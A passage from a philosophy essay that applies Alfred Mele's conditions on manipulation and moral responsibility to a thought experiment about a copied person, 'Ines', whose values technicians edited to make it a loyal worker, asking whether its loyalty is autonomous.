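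The kind woman who wakes with a killer's values meets every clause. In *Manipulated Agents*, Alfred R. Mele holds the killer responsible for the murder he commits, but not the woman for hers.

To test the copy, we need an act that Ines's settled values had ruled out even wanting to do. Filling in a grant application would fail the first clause, because she had wanted to do that for years. Suppose instead that the copy gives up all its friends for good so that it can work longer hours, that this is an act of the kind we need, and that the edit was drastic enough to meet the fourth clause.

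If the copy shares Ines's past, it held those values for years and was responsible for them, so it meets the first two clauses. But it also approved the edit on Monday, so it fails the third. One could fairly object that Ines agreed only to be served, not to undergo the edit herself. But the third clause also requires that the person not be responsible for the manipulation, and she ordered it. Similarly, a poacher who walks into his own trap is responsible for the trap even though he did not consent to being caught.

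If the copy is a new person, it did not approve the edit. But it also had no values on Tuesday for anyone to transform. It fails the first three clauses. Mele says the same of an imaginary agent who comes into existence instantly with a little boy's psychology and meets none of the four.

So the condition does not apply to the copy, whether or not it shares Ines's past. The copy may still not be free, because NFMR can only show that someone is not free. Mele himself refuses to hold some people responsible even though NFMR doesn't cover them. Mickey is a nice boy who does a good deed for a playmate. Mike is a badly behaved boy until manipulators replace his values with ones like Mickey's while he sleeps, and the next morning he does the same good deed. Mike is too young to have been responsible for a long-standing set of values, so NFMR doesn't cover him, but Mele is strongly disinclined to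 give him credit. The manipulators implanted the new values without Mike's consent, those values were very different from the ones they erased, and without the manipulation he would have had no chance of doing the good deed.

All these reasons apply to the copy that refused at noon, even if it was a new person at nine. It already had values when the technicians changed them, it had just refused, and it would not be working if they hadn't changed its values. The copy in the original story is closer to a third boy, an instant agent who starts with Mickey's psychology. Mele is undecided about whether that boy is responsible.

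Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey for an unkind act if manipulators had given him a rascal's values, partly because of the control that children gain over their values by learning from what they do. A copy has had no such control one second after waking but a good deal after a month, and the wrong in overriding that control presumably grows with the time the copy has been awake.

Mele quotes Ishtiyaque Haji's view that responsibility does not require a past, but that anyone who has a past must have one of the right sort. Under a rule like this, a maker who wanted a responsible servant would do better to create one than to alter an existing person, even if the two ended up with identical minds. Mele says it might be true that people who are not responsible for any part of the psychology behind an act are not fully responsible for the act. If it is, the difference in responsibility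 between the two servants would be smaller, and a copy created on Thursday could be at most partly responsible for its loyal work that day.

### Whether being able to give the loyalty up settles it

In his earlier work on autonomy, Mele imagined Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values. She has a robust ability to shed any of them, much as we can refrain from acting on a desire we can resist. Mele argued that, other things being equal, nothing prevents Athena from having her values autonomously, and that if she could shed them instantly, she might have them autonomously from her first moment. He has never claimed that such a being is possible. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of thought, the way she came to exist would leave her with no thoughts. The copy doesn't have this problem, since its psychology comes from someone who really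 had one. Mele accepts that a minuteling can get beliefs and values that way.

So if the copy can give up its loyalty as Athena can, its loyalty could be autonomous on Thursday morning even if it is a new person. If it shares Ines's past, it also has her approval. Either way, its autonomy doesn't depend on Monday's decision. Ines might not like this solution, because a copy that can drop its loyalty may do so.

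If the copy cannot give up the loyalty, that alone doesn't show that the loyalty isn't its own, just as Luther's convictions could be his own even though he couldn't give them up. We then have to ask how the copy became unable to give it up. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged their own manipulation, but it covers the copy only if the copy shares Ines's past, so it then matters again whether the copy was there on Monday. Even if it was, the exception would cover only how the loyalty developed, and Weimer's conditions for keeping it autonomously would still apply.

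It may be hard to tell which kind of loyalty a copy has. Athena can still shed her values on days when she is content with them, so a copy that never leaves may still be able to. NFMR's fourth clause offers a better test than waiting to see whether the copy leaves, because it concerns which values a person's ability to do otherwise depends on. If the copy could refuse to work on Saturday because it misses its friends, its ability to refuse would depend on a wish that Ines had long before anyone edited the file. If it could refuse only because the technicians had told it to stop when the budget ran out, the refusal would come from them, as the loyalty did.

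Nobody could run this test on Beth, because the dean kept no record of her old mind. Ines's technicians have both Tuesday's file and Wednesday's, and in principle they could list every wish they weakened or removed. The copy could read the list on its first morning.
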